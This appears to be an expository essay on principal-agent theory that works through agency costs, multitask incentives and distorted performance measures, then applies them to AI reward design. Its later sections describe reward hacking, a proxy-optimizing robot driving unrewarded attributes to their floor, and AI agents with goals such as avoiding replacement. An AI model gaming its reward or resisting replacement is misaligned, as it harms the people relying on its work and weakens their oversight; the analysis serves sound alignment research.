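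The agency cost also falls to zero when *c* is high enough, if the principal can drop the project and earn nothing. With hidden effort, the project stops being worthwhile once *c* passes about 2.42, where the agency cost is about 5.8. Above that point, the agency cost is whatever the project would have earned with observable effort, which falls to zero at about 2.65. When *c* is higher still, the principal would drop the project even if effort were observable, so there is no agency cost.

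The extra pay for risk also rises with the square of the effort cost when there are more than two results. Stole gives an example with three, in which effort changes the probabilities of the worst, middle and best results from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The middle result is by far the strongest evidence of shirking. With the same utility function and outside option, and an effort cost *c* of 2, the cheapest contract pays about 135 after the worst result, 52 after the middle one and 176 after the best. The extra pay for risk is *c*² divided by the variance of the likelihood ratio, which is 1.245 here and 1 in the two-result project. When *c* is 2, the extra pay in this example is 3.2.

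An optimal contract can pay less for a better result. According to Dean, Grossman and Hart proved that little can be said about the shape of pay in general, except that neither the agent's pay nor the principal's share can fall all the way from the worst result to the best. As the cost of effort falls, pay still dips at the middle result, but the differences between the payments shrink. At *c* = 0.1, the three payments are about 101.6, 97.2 and 103.3.

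The agency cost vanishes with more actions too, provided there are finitely many. Let the effort cost of action *a* be *c* times some number *k*(*a*), and let one action have a higher average output than any other. The principal offers pay that gives the agent a utility of *m* + *cBx* after output *x*, where *m* and *B* are constants. The agent's expected utility from an action is then

*m* + *c* × (*B* × average output − *k*(*a*)).

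If *B* is large enough, the most productive action has the highest value in the bracket. The required *B* does not depend on *c*, so the part of pay that varies with output shrinks in proportion to *c*, and the cost of the risk shrinks in proportion to *c*². Once *c* is small enough, a fully informed principal would also want the most productive action. The agency cost of this simple contract therefore goes to zero, and so does that of the best contract, which must do at least as well.

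### Rents under limited liability

If a risk-neutral agent's pay has a floor, the rent it can earn also vanishes as the effort cost falls to zero, though more slowly.

Let the probability of success be *p*ₕ with effort and *p*ₗ without. The floor on pay and the agent's outside option are both zero. The principal pays nothing after failure, since any such payment would weaken the incentive to work, and a bonus *b* after success. The agent works if

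*p*ₕ*b* − *c* ≥ *p*ₗ*b*,

so the smallest sufficient bonus is

*b* = *c*/(*p*ₕ − *p*ₗ).

The agent receives *p*ₕ*b* on average. Subtracting the effort cost leaves a rent of

*p*ₕ*c*/(*p*ₕ − *p*ₗ) − *c* = *p*ₗ*c*/(*p*ₕ − *p*ₗ).

The agent could earn this much by accepting the job and doing nothing, because it would still collect the bonus with probability *p*ₗ. The principal cannot take this money away without either charging the agent for failure or losing the agent's effort.

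With the project's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the bonus is 2.5*c* and the rent is exactly *c*, which matches the earlier rent of 44 for an effort cost of 44. If effort costs 4.4, the bonus is 11 and the rent is 4.4. If effort is free, both are zero, and the principal can pay a flat wage of zero.

Unlike the cost of risk, a rent goes to the agent. Effort raises the project's average yield by 80, so the two parties together gain from it whenever *c* is below 80. The principal has to pay 2*c* on average for effort, so she wants it only if *c* is below 40. If *c* is between 40 and 80, the agent shirks even though effort would be worth its cost. If *c* is below 40, the agent works and nothing is wasted, but the principal is poorer by *c* than if effort were observable.

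Carroll extends the formula to any number of effort levels, assuming that higher effort makes higher output relatively more likely and that its returns diminish. The cheapest contract pays only for the highest output. The bonus depends on how much more the desired effort costs than the next level down, and on how much more often it produces the highest output. Higher effort leaves the agent with a larger rent, so the principal never asks for more than the efficient level and may ask for less.

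A small effort cost *c* keeps the rent small only if *c* is also small relative to how much effort raises the probability of success. In an example by Georgiadis, success is worth 1 and is certain with effort, but has probability *p* without it. Without a floor on pay, the principal could pay *c* after success and fine the agent at least *pc*/(1 − *p*) after failure. With a floor at zero, the bonus is *c*/(1 − *p*) and the rent is *pc*/(1 − *p*).

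Suppose the task succeeds nine times out of ten even if the agent does nothing. The bonus is then 10*c* and the rent 9*c*. Effort is efficient if it costs less than 0.1, but the principal will pay for it only if it costs less than 0.01. An agent may therefore shirk even when effort costs little, if effort rarely changes the outcome.

### Effort needs a limit

So far the agent has had only a few actions to choose from. If the agent can always work harder, lowering the cost of effort has quite different consequences, because the principal also wants more effort when it costs less.

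The standard illustration is a model in which pay is a linear function of the result. Holmstrom presents it in the slides and credits its justification to his 1987 work with Paul Milgrom. The agent chooses effort *t*, and the result is *t* plus normally distributed noise with variance σ². The agent receives a fixed sum plus a share α of the result. It has constant risk aversion *r*, so it would give up ½*r*α²σ², called the risk premium, to remove the risk from its pay.

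Let the effort cost, in money, be ½*ct*². An extra unit of effort brings the agent α and costs it *ct*, so it chooses *t* = α/*c*. The fixed sum only divides the gains between the two parties. The principal therefore picks the share that makes the total as large as possible:

α/*c* − α²/(2*c*) − ½*r*α²σ².

The terms are the average result, the effort cost and the risk premium. Setting the derivative to zero gives

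α = 1/(1 + *rc*σ²).

As *c* falls to zero, this share rises to 1, so the contract approaches a sale of the project to the agent rather than a flat wage. A small rise in the share raises effort by 1/*c* times as much, so the lower *c* is, the more output the principal gains by exposing the agent to risk.

The agency cost also moves in the wrong direction. With observable effort, the agent would bear no risk and choose *t* = 1/*c*, for a total gain of 1/(2*c*). With hidden effort, the gain is α/(2*c*). The difference is

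*r*σ²/(2(1 + *rc*σ²)),

which rises towards ½*r*σ² as *c* falls. It does become negligible relative to the total gain, but only because that gain grows without limit. At *c* = 0 the model has no solution.

A limit on effort reverses these results. Suppose the agent cannot do more than *T*, because its hours or capacity are limited. When *c* is small, a share of only *cT* is enough for the agent to reach the limit, and a larger share would add risk without adding effort. The risk premium is ½*r*(*cT*)²σ², which is proportional to the square of *c*, as in the project with two actions. The table sets *r*σ² and *T* to 1.

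| *c* | Share without a limit | Agency cost without a limit | Share with a limit | Agency cost with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.333 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.455 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | No solution | No solution | 0 | 0 |

At *c* = 1, the limit makes no difference because the agent stops at half of it. When *c* is below about 0.62, the principal wants the agent to work at the limit, and the two models give different results. The last row is the case in Holmström's footnote 13, where effort is free up to a point and impossible beyond it.

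The limit can also come from the work itself. Diamond (1995), in *Managerial Incentives*, observes that when the cost of each unit of effort falls, the total cost need not fall, since effort may rise. Diamond therefore assumes that extra effort stops adding benefit at some finite level, so a principal has no use for unlimited effort, however low its cost. For example, after enough checks of a short document for errors, another reading finds nothing.

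The same model shows why a liking for work may not reduce the agency cost. Suppose the agent would do an amount *b* without being paid for it, so that its effort cost is ½*c*(*t* − *b*)², the U-shaped cost from Holmstrom's slides. The agent now chooses *t* = *b* + α/*c*. Its effort is higher by *b* whatever its share, so the best share and the agency cost are the same as before. A flat wage is enough only when the principal wants no more than *b*, as happens when the agent would happily do *T*, the most it can do.

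### Who breaks the tie

Under a flat wage, an agent with no effort cost is indifferent between all its actions, so it has no reason to shirk or to work. The first-best result therefore depends on Holmström's convention that an indifferent agent takes the action the principal prefers.

Carroll gets the same effect by writing a recommended action into the contract, and the agent follows the recommendation unless another action makes it better off. This tie-breaking convention matters even when effort is costly, because the cheapest contract typically leaves the agent indifferent between the desired action and some easier one. In the two-action project, with pay of 169 and 64, the agent gets a utility of 10 whether it works or shirks.

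When effort costs nothing, an agent on a flat wage is indifferent among all actions, including the most harmful, so any small private stake decides which one it takes. Suppose that effort in the project costs the agent 0.001. A flat wage of 100.02 would compensate it for working, but it receives the same wage if it doesn't work and saves 0.001, so it shirks. The average yield drops from 160 to 80, and the principal's profit of about 60 becomes a loss of about 20. Under a flat wage, the outcome jumps as soon as the effort cost rises above zero.

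The best contract has no such jump. It pays about 100.03 after success and 99.98 after failure. This difference of 0.05 is enough to make the agent willing to work, which preserves a yield of 80. The extra pay for bearing risk is one millionth.

A principal who does not know the agent's exact stake can offer a somewhat larger bonus as a precaution. Suppose the principal believes that effort is free but wants to guard against any private stake worth up to 0.1 in utility, or about 2 in money at this level of pay. A utility gap of 0.25 between success and failure is enough. The agent then earns 101.00 after success and 96.04 after failure, or 100.01 on average, so the precaution costs 0.01. If the stake is smaller than 0.1, the agent strictly prefers to work. A larger private benefit would require a larger bonus, and the cost would rise with the square of the benefit.

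Even when a small incentive is enough to induce effort, the contract still has to reward the right choices. In Diamond's model, a manager first decides whether to make an effort and then chooses freely among several strategies for the firm. The manager is risk-neutral, and pay cannot fall below zero. Diamond asks what the best contract looks like as the effort cost becomes small relative to the firm's revenue.

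Suppose a firm can earn 0, 100 or 200. Without effort, the probabilities of 100 and 200 are 0.4 and 0.1. With effort, the manager can choose any probability *g* of earning 100 within some range, and the probability of earning 200 is then 0.6 − *g*². Average revenue peaks at 132.5, when *g* = 0.25.

Paying only when the firm earns 200 would be the cheapest way to reward effort alone, since that result is the best evidence of effort. But the manager would then set *g* to zero to make the bonus as likely as possible, and average revenue would fall to 120. To get the manager to choose a *g* of 0.25, the principal has to pay in proportion to revenue, half as much for 100 as for 200. The best contract is a compromise between rewarding effort cheaply and getting the manager to choose that *g*.

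| Effort cost | Pay if revenue is 100 | Pay if revenue is 200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.31 | 25.77 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.74 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.137 | 0.276 | 0.50 |

As the effort cost falls, both payments shrink towards zero, but their ratio approaches one half. Diamond proves more generally that pay converges to this proportional form when the manager can adjust the probabilities of the results freely enough. When the effort cost is small, the principal saves little by fine-tuning pay to detect shirking, and can lose a lot by distorting the manager's choices.

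For the same reason, the principal should eventually stop comparing the firm with its rivals, even though such comparisons can reveal effort. A manager whose pay depends on beating the industry may give up average revenue to change how closely the firm's results follow its rivals'.

If the effort cost is exactly zero and the manager breaks ties in the firm's favour, paying nothing also achieves the highest revenue. Diamond's limit is more useful because it doesn't depend on how the manager breaks ties between strategies. Once the manager has made the effort, proportional pay makes them strictly prefer the strategy that earns the most.

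Diamond considers the objection that managers might not bother to choose well if little depended on it, since choosing may take effort too. He answers that pay approaches a sloping line, not a flat salary. This is convincing for the large firms Diamond has in mind, where effort costs are small only relative to profits in the billions, and the manager's pay still varies by millions. If the effort cost is small in absolute terms, the payments are small as well. Even a modest cost of comparing the strategies could then exceed what the manager gains by picking the best one, and the principal would have to pay enough to cover that cost too.

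## Several tasks, one of them measured: what remains without a cost of effort

Diamond's proportional pay leads a manager to choose well because the firm can measure revenue, which is what it wants the manager to raise. Many principals can measure only part of what they want. A school can test whether pupils have learned arithmetic, but it has no comparable test of whether a teacher made them curious.

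Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discussed the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect whatever the tests left out. A model with a single kind of effort cannot represent this worry, since its agent has no other task to neglect.

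### A job with several tasks

In the 1991 model, the agent chooses a vector *t* = (*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ), the time or effort it gives to each task. The agent's cost is *C*(*t*) and the principal's benefit is *B*(*t*), both measured in money. The principal sees only noisy measures. In the simplest case, the measure of task *i* is *x*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is normally distributed noise. Pay is a linear function of the measures, α₁*x*₁ + … + αₙ*x*ₙ + β.

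As in the linear model with one task, the agent has constant risk aversion *r*, and the fixed sum β only divides the gains. The principal therefore chooses the rates α to maximize the two parties' total gain,

*B*(*t*) − *C*(*t*) − ½*r* × (variance of pay),

knowing that the agent will choose *t* to suit itself. The benefit *B* need not be among the things the principal can measure. If it isn't, the principal cannot base pay on it, and selling the project may not be possible either. For this reason the model can produce an agency cost even when the agent is risk-neutral.

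An agent that does some of every task works on each until αᵢ = *C*ᵢ, where αᵢ is the pay for an extra unit of task *i* and *C*ᵢ is its marginal cost. The tasks interact through *C*₁₂, the amount by which an extra unit of *t*₁ raises the marginal cost of *t*₂. *C*₁₂ is positive for a teacher with a crowded day, because each hour of test preparation makes it harder to fit in an hour of anything else.

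Suppose the school can measure only *t*₁, the teaching of basic skills. The other task, *t*₂, earns the teacher nothing, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers do some of it anyway, up to the point where its marginal cost reaches zero. If *t*₁ rises by one unit, the marginal cost of *t*₂ rises by *C*₁₂, and the teacher cuts *t*₂ by *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ to bring it back to zero. (*C*₂₂ is the rate at which the marginal cost of *t*₂ rises with *t*₂ itself.) An extra unit of basic skills is therefore worth less to the school than it seems, and the best rate is

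α₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)),

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the marginal benefits of the two tasks and σ² is the variance of the noise in *x*₁.

If *B*₁, *B*₂, *C*₁₁, *C*₂₂ and *r*σ² all equal 1 and the tasks do not interact, the best rate is 0.5. It drops to 0.29 if *C*₁₂ is 0.5, and rises to 0.86 if the tasks help each other, so that *C*₁₂ is −0.5. If *C*₁₂ is 0.5 and the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one, the best rate is zero.

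A principal can encourage a task by paying for it or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. Holmström explains in his Nobel lecture why paying less can help even when the principal can measure the competing task perfectly. If the rate starts at the level that would be right for that task alone, a small cut does almost no harm there and some good on the other task.

In this formula, tasks compete only through the agent's cost function, and *C*₁₂ is zero for an agent with no cost of effort. Even then, the principal can't safely reward whatever it can measure, as the ten-hour example below shows.

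### The home contractor

Holmstrom and Milgrom drop the usual assumption that all work is unpleasant. Their worker has a U-shaped cost of effort, like the one in Holmstrom's later slides. The cost depends on total time worked, and its slope *C*′ is zero or negative up to a time *t̄*, where the slope is zero. On a flat wage, the worker puts in *t̄* hours. The worker doesn't care how those hours are divided between tasks, and so is willing to follow instructions.

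In the linear model with one task, a liking for work changes neither the best share nor the agency cost, as long as the principal wants more than the agent would do unpaid. This liking matters much more with several tasks, because the principal can get whatever she cannot measure only from work the agent does unpaid.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a puzzle about home remodeling. Remodeling contracts rarely reward the builder for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disrupt the homeowner's life. Contracts for commercial buildings often do. The homeowner can measure the attention *t*₁ that the builder gives to finishing on time, but not the attention *t*₂ given to courtesy, detail and helpful advice. Suppose both are valuable, but a job done with none of the second is worthless, so *B*(*t*₁, 0) = 0. The best linear contract is then a flat wage, even if the builder is risk-neutral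 (their Proposition 1).

The proof compares three cases.

- If α is zero, the builder works *t̄* hours and divides them as instructed. The homeowner picks the division with the highest benefit, *B*\*, which is positive. The total gain is *B*\* − *C*(*t̄*).
- If α is positive, an hour of punctuality costs the builder the same as an hour of care and pays more. The builder therefore sets *t*₂ to zero, the job is worthless, and the total gain is at most −*C*(*t̄*).
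- If α is negative, the builder avoids the measured task and spends *t̄* hours on care alone. The homeowner could have asked for this division under a flat wage, so the total gain is no higher than before.

The flat wage is the best available contract here, but it need not achieve the first-best. Suppose *B* = √(*t*₁*t*₂) and *C* = 0.05(*t* − 10)², where *t* is total time. On a flat wage, the builder works 10 hours, 5 on each task, for a total gain of 5. If the homeowner could observe everything, they would ask for 15 hours, which produce a benefit of 7.5 at a cost of 1.25, for a gain of 6.25. The agency cost is therefore 1.25. The builder shirks by five hours, and the homeowner cannot use a reward for punctuality to get those hours, because any such reward would also pull hours away from care.

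Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that commercial construction is more standardized, so commercial buyers can specify and check quality, and rewarding speed is less dangerous. They concede that another possible explanation is that homeowners often change the design midway, which would nullify a clause about the completion date.

They find further support in studies of electronics firms by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein. Firms that found it hard to measure an individual's sales tended to employ their own salespeople instead of using independent representatives. The model predicts this correlation, but the correlation cannot show that neglect of unmeasured work was the reason for it.

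Holmstrom and Milgrom also observe that if *B* = −*C*, the principal and the agent have the same objective, and a flat wage achieves the first-best without incentive pay. This agent enjoys the work exactly as much as the principal benefits from it, so it prefers the right division of its time without being told. An agent with no cost of effort has no such preference, and the principal has to rely on its willingness to follow instructions.

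### Ten hours and no cost of effort

Without a cost of effort, the agent faces only a limit of 10 hours. The benefit is still √(*t*₁*t*₂), and the principal can still measure only *t*₁.

On a flat wage, the agent is indifferent to how it divides its time. The principal asks for 5 hours on each task and gets a benefit of √(5 × 5) = 5, the most that 10 hours can produce. The agency cost of 1.25 falls to zero because the principal no longer wants hours that the agent is reluctant to work.

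Suppose the principal instead pays a rate α for each hour of the measured task. The agent gains α and loses nothing for each hour it moves from *t*₂ to *t*₁, so it moves all of them. The benefit is then √(10 × 0) = 0. This happens at any positive rate, whether one cent or a thousand dollars. The agent still works all 10 hours, so it is not shirking.

The response would be gradual if the agent cared about how it divided its time. Suppose it dislikes monotony, so that spending 5 + *d* hours on the measured task and 5 − *d* on the other has a cost of ½*kd*². A rate of α then shifts *d* = α/*k* hours to the measured task, up to the limit of 5. The table shows the effect of a rate of 0.3 as *k* falls.

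| *k* | Hours on measured task | Hours on unmeasured task | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.99 |
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 4.00 |
| 0.07 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 2.58 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

With a single task and a limit on effort, the agency cost shrinks as the cost of effort falls, and the principal can add a small bonus as a precaution for almost no money. When there are several tasks and only one is measured, the same bonus does more harm as the cost of effort falls, because less deters the agent from concentrating on the measured task.

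The response softens if the cost rises as the division of time becomes more lopsided. A cost that depends only on total time does not have this effect, even when it is curved, as the home contractor's is. The builder still abandons care completely for any positive rate.

Also measuring the other task helps only if both tasks are paid at the same rate. Holmström points out that when two tasks are perfect substitutes for the agent, the principal has to reward them equally to get both. If the rates are 0.30 and 0.31, the agent with 10 hours spends all of them on the task that pays 0.31. If the rates are equal, the agent is indifferent again and follows instructions, so the principal gets the same benefit as under a flat wage but may have to compensate the agent for risk.

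The collapse also depends on a reward that always rises with the measure. If the principal can measure *t*₁ exactly, it can pay for the first 5 hours and nothing more, and the agent will spend the rest as instructed. This fails when the measure has normally distributed noise, because each hour beyond the fifth makes the measure slightly less likely to fall short of 5. The agent then spends all its time on the measured task again. Deducting pay for any departure from 5, in either direction, would still work with a risk-neutral agent. But the principal would have to know the right number of hours in advance, in which case it could simply instruct the agent to work them.

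Another remedy is to split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a principal with two agents should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other. If an agent can do only the measured tasks, rewarding them takes no time away from other work.

### Measures that reward the wrong thing

A performance measure can distort incentives even if it has no noise. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied contracts that base pay on a measure other than the principal's objective, and found that they generally fail to give first-best incentives even when the agent is risk-neutral. How far they fall short depends on how the measure is related to the objective.

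Holmström's lecture gives a two-task version. The principal values only honest work, *e*₁, but the measure is *e*₁ + *e*₂, where *e*₂ is manipulation. Let the agent's cost be ½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²). If the agent is paid α per unit of the measure, he does α of each. The total gain, honest work minus the cost of both activities, is α − α². It peaks at ¼ when α = ½, which is half the first-best gain of ½. At α = 1, the right rate for an undistorted measure, the total gain is zero because the cost of manipulation offsets the net gain from honest work.

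Powell's lecture notes *EC 2010B* (2018) describe this geometrically. One arrow represents how much each activity contributes to the objective, another represents how much each contributes to the measure, and θ is the angle between them. If the arrows have the same length, the best rate is cos θ times the value of the objective. At this rate, the total gain is cos² θ times the first-best gain. In Holmström's example, the angle is 45 degrees, so the contract achieves half of the first-best gain.

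The angle is informative because the agent's cost is curved. Suppose an honest hour raises the measure by 1. With the curved cost, increasing the effect of an hour of manipulation from 1 to 1.01 would lower the achievable fraction from 50% to 49.5%. Now suppose the agent has no cost of effort, only a limit of 10 hours. If an hour of manipulation raises the measure by 1.01, any reward leads the agent to manipulate for all 10 hours. If it raises the measure by 0.99, the agent does not manipulate at all, and the reward does no harm. A small error in judging how easy it is to cheat therefore matters far more when effort has no cost.

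Holmström's main illustration is the American bank Wells Fargo, which pressed its branch managers to sell more products and measured their performance daily. Some managers opened accounts for customers without their knowledge. The fake accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but they cost it $185 million in penalties and damaged its reputation. The managers were working, but the bank had motivated them to do the wrong thing.

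Powell shows that if a principal cannot measure a harmful activity but can forbid it, a ban is worthwhile whenever it brings the performance measure closer to the principal's objective. In Holmström's example, banning manipulation makes the two match perfectly.

### A resource limit in place of effort cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyze a principal-agent problem in which the agent, which they call a robot, has no cost of effort. A person's utility *U* depends on *L* attributes of the world. A resource constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, limits which states *s* of the world are possible. Here *C* represents scarce resources, not anyone's disutility. Both *U* and *C* are continuous and rise with every attribute. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall.

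The person gives the robot a proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes but leaves out at least one. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

By their Theorem 1, every omitted attribute ends at its floor if this process settles down. If one stayed above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled. In the ten-hour example, the constraint is *t*₁ + *t*₂ − 10 ≤ 0 and the floor is zero hours, so *t*₂ ends at zero.

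Whether this is a disaster depends on the floor and on how much the attribute matters. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which it can be arbitrarily bad. For every level of utility *u*, the set of possible states that give the person at least *u* must be compact, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*. If this holds, then for every *u* and every such proxy, the robot eventually brings utility down to *u* or lower, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

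The proof extends the previous argument. By compactness, one of the possible states with utility of at least *u* has the highest proxy score. Lowering an omitted attribute in that state and raising a rewarded one increases the score further. The highest scores therefore all belong to states with utility below *u*, and the robot's search ends in one of those states.

For example, let *U* = −e^(−*s*₁) − e^(−*s*₂), with the constraint *s*₁ + *s*₂ ≤ 0. The best state is (0, 0), where utility is −2. A robot rewarded for *s*₁ alone pushes *s*₂ to its floor. Utility falls to −3.1 if the floor is −1, to −7.5 if it is −2, and to −148 if it is −5. The condition fails if utility is *s*₁ + *s*₂, because the gain on *s*₁ then equals the loss on *s*₂, and utility stays at zero however low the floor is.

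The theorem thus relies on diminishing returns or rising opportunity costs, and on a robot that optimizes its proxy as far as it can. Optimizing the proxy may well be useful at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommendation system whose owner cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and its proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If it raises those two equally and lowers the other two equally, utility rises to 20 when all four are at 5, then falls to about 14 when diversity and well-being reach zero.

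Wang and Huang (2026) apply the Holmström–Milgrom argument to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Their agent divides a fixed budget among dimensions of quality, each with diminishing returns. It gives weight λ to its evaluation and 1 − λ to what the principal wants. They prove that if λ is positive and the evaluation misses some dimension, the agent's allocation is worse than the first-best, and the agent never spends more than the first-best amount on a dimension the evaluation misses.

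Diminishing returns make the distortion gradual. Suppose the agent divides a budget of 10 between two equally valuable dimensions, each yielding the square root of the resources spent on it. The first-best allocation is 5 on each, for a total value of 4.47. If λ is 0.5 and the evaluation rewards one dimension at its true value, the agent spends 8 on that dimension and 2 on the other, and the total value falls only to 4.24. If λ is 0.9, the agent spends 9.9 and 0.1, and the total value is 3.46.

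Wang and Huang propose an index to predict such distortions before a system is released. For each dimension, the index is the weight the agent gives it divided by the weight the principal gives it. They read a value above 1 as a sign of too much investment and a value below 1 as a sign of too little. This reading is unreliable. In the example with λ at one half, the measured dimension has an index of 1 and still receives 8 instead of 5. Whether a dimension receives too much or too little depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions.

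They also argue that the problem grows as AI agents get more tools, because every pair of tools that can interact adds something to evaluate. With 10 tools there could be 55 dimensions of quality, and with 100 tools there could be 5,050. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero. This share counts every dimension equally, but the loss to the principal also depends on how much the uncovered dimensions matter, which the proof does not address.

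Small errors in a reward can also have abrupt effects when an agent acts over time. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to the final one. The final goal carries a large reward *M*, but after reaching it the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the reward function mistakenly gives the agent an average of *M*/20 for staying at the intermediate goal, the best policy is to stay there forever.

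### What a flat wage could mean for a trained system

In reinforcement learning, developers write a reward function that assigns a value to what an AI system does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this function to an incomplete contract, which does not cover every action and circumstance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the comparison alongside Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

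Contracts and reward functions both have gaps because the people who write them cannot foresee everything and because drafting and engineering are expensive. Contracts also have gaps because courts cannot verify some facts, and reward functions because no known technique can teach some goals. People may leave either kind of gap on purpose and plan to fill it later.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude from Baker and from Holmstrom and Milgrom that it is sometimes better to leave an easily measured action out of the contract. At the extreme, the contract pays a flat wage, and it is not obvious what the equivalent would be for an AI system.

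One candidate is a constant reward during training. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the system produces output *y*, and let *p*′(*y*) be the change in that probability when training adjusts an internal parameter slightly. The effect on the average reward is the sum of *R*(*y*)*p*′(*y*) over all outputs, where *R*(*y*) is the reward. If every output gets the same reward, the increases and decreases in probability cancel and the effect is zero, as it is under a flat wage in Holmström's 1979 model.

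The consequences differ, however, because an indifferent worker can still follow an instruction. In training, the reward is itself more like an instruction than a wage, and a constant reward doesn't specify what to do. It gives the learning algorithm no basis for favoring one adjustment over another, so on average the system keeps doing what it did before. In the ten-hour example, a system that began by spending 9 hours on one task would still do so after training.

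A closer parallel is a system that has finished training. Its user can tell it what to do without offering any reward that depends on the result, much as the homeowner instructs the builder. This can work as well as Proposition 1 suggests if the system follows instructions even about things nobody will measure. But it learned to follow instructions in training, where its developers could reward only what they or their evaluation software could detect. Any distortion it acquired then will remain even if its user offers no such reward.

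Instructions are incomplete too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that human contracts work partly because law and culture supply terms that nobody wrote down. For example, a builder told to finish by Friday knows not to leave the wiring exposed. They treat building AI that can supply such terms as a research problem in its own right.

In Wang and Huang's model, if the evaluation rewards nothing, the agent's remaining weights are the principal's own multiplied by 1 − λ. The agent then chooses the first-best allocation for any λ below 1. Their theorem excludes this case by assuming that every measured dimension carries a positive reward. A limited budget therefore causes the distortion only in combination with a partial reward. But the agent chooses well under a flat reward only because the model assumes that earlier training has already made it care about what the principal wants. If λ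 were 1, removing the evaluation would leave the agent with no objective.

Developers who must use a reward may be able to keep changing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that rewarding a proxy made up of the attributes that currently matter most, relative to the resources they use, improves the outcome for a while, as long as the robot does not waste resources. Suppose the agent starts by spending 2 of the ten hours on the measured task and 8 on the other, for a benefit of 4. Rewarding the measured task then helps, because each hour moved to it raises the benefit until both tasks get five hours. The developers have to stop or change the reward at that point, because moving more hours would lower the benefit.

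With smooth functions and diminishing returns, the process converges on the best possible state if the robot can also hold everything outside the proxy constant and the person repeatedly rewards the attributes that matter most and least at that moment. Both methods require the person to observe every attribute, including those missing from the reward. They help when developers can recognize a good outcome but cannot write a formula for it. A homeowner who can't tell whether the builder took care would not know when to change the reward.

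## Conflicts of interest that need no cost of effort

On a flat wage, the agent with ten hours follows instructions because it does not care how it spends them. Many agents do care, for reasons unrelated to how tiring the work is. A manager may prefer the project that suits their own research, or want a bigger department than the owner would choose. A flat wage leaves such an agent free to do what it prefers, so a principal can have an agency problem even with an agent that never minds working.

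### A pet project in place of effort

This example uses the same project worth 200 but removes the effort cost. The agent can work on the principal's project, which then succeeds with probability 0.8, or on a pet project, which lowers that probability to 0.4. Both are equally easy, but the pet project gives the agent a private benefit (a gain from the action itself, not from pay) of 2 in utility. The agent's utility from pay is still the square root of the pay, and its outside option is still worth 10.

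A principal who can observe the agent's choice pays a flat wage of 100. If the choice is hidden, an agent paid this wage chooses its own project, which gives it a utility of 12, over the principal's, which gives it 10. To prevent this, the principal has to pay more after success than after failure. With *s* and *f* again standing for the square roots of pay after success and failure, the incentive constraint is still *s* − *f* ≥ 5, because giving up a benefit of 2 reduces the agent's utility by as much as an effort cost of 2 did.

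The agent no longer needs compensation for effort, so the participation constraint only requires the weighted average of *s* and *f* to be 10. The cheapest contract therefore has *s* = 11 and *f* = 6. It pays 121 after success and 36 after failure, which averages 0.8 × 121 + 0.2 × 36 = 104. The agency cost is again 4.

The two examples match because an incentive constraint compares actions. Let *v*(*a*) be whatever the agent gets from action *a* apart from pay, so that its utility is *U*(*w*) + *v*(*a*). An effort cost is the special case *v*(*a*) = −*V*(*a*). Only the difference in *v* between actions matters. In this project, the agency cost is the square of that difference.

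| Private payoff from the principal's project | Private payoff from the alternative | First-best wage | Average pay if hidden | Agency cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 144 | 148 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 100 | 104 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 81 | 85 | 4 |

The agent in the last row enjoys the principal's project and would do it for less than its outside wage. It still needs the same incentive as the others because it enjoys something else more.

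A flat wage achieves the first-best with a risk-neutral principal if no other action gives the agent a higher private payoff than the first-best action does. The absence of a cost of effort is enough to ensure this only if the agent has no other stake in what it does. In the proofs of Holmström and of Grossman and Hart, *V* can stand for any such stake.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* bases its case on this broader kind of conflict, arguing that AI agents hold information their supervisors lack and may have goals of their own, such as avoiding replacement. Its worked example is still the gold miner who dislikes hard work. A miner who didn't mind digging but would rather look for fossils would need the same bonus if the fossils were worth as much to him as avoiding hard work is to the original miner.

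### Perquisites and borrowed money

Michael Jensen and William Meckling put private benefits at the centre of their 1976 theory of the firm. In their theory, the manager enjoys perquisites, such as a lavish office, at the firm's expense. Suppose a perquisite costs the firm 100 and is worth 60 to the manager. A manager who owns the whole firm turns it down, but one who has sold half of the shares bears only 50 of the cost and so takes it. The manager gains 10 and the other shareholders lose 50, for a combined loss of 40.

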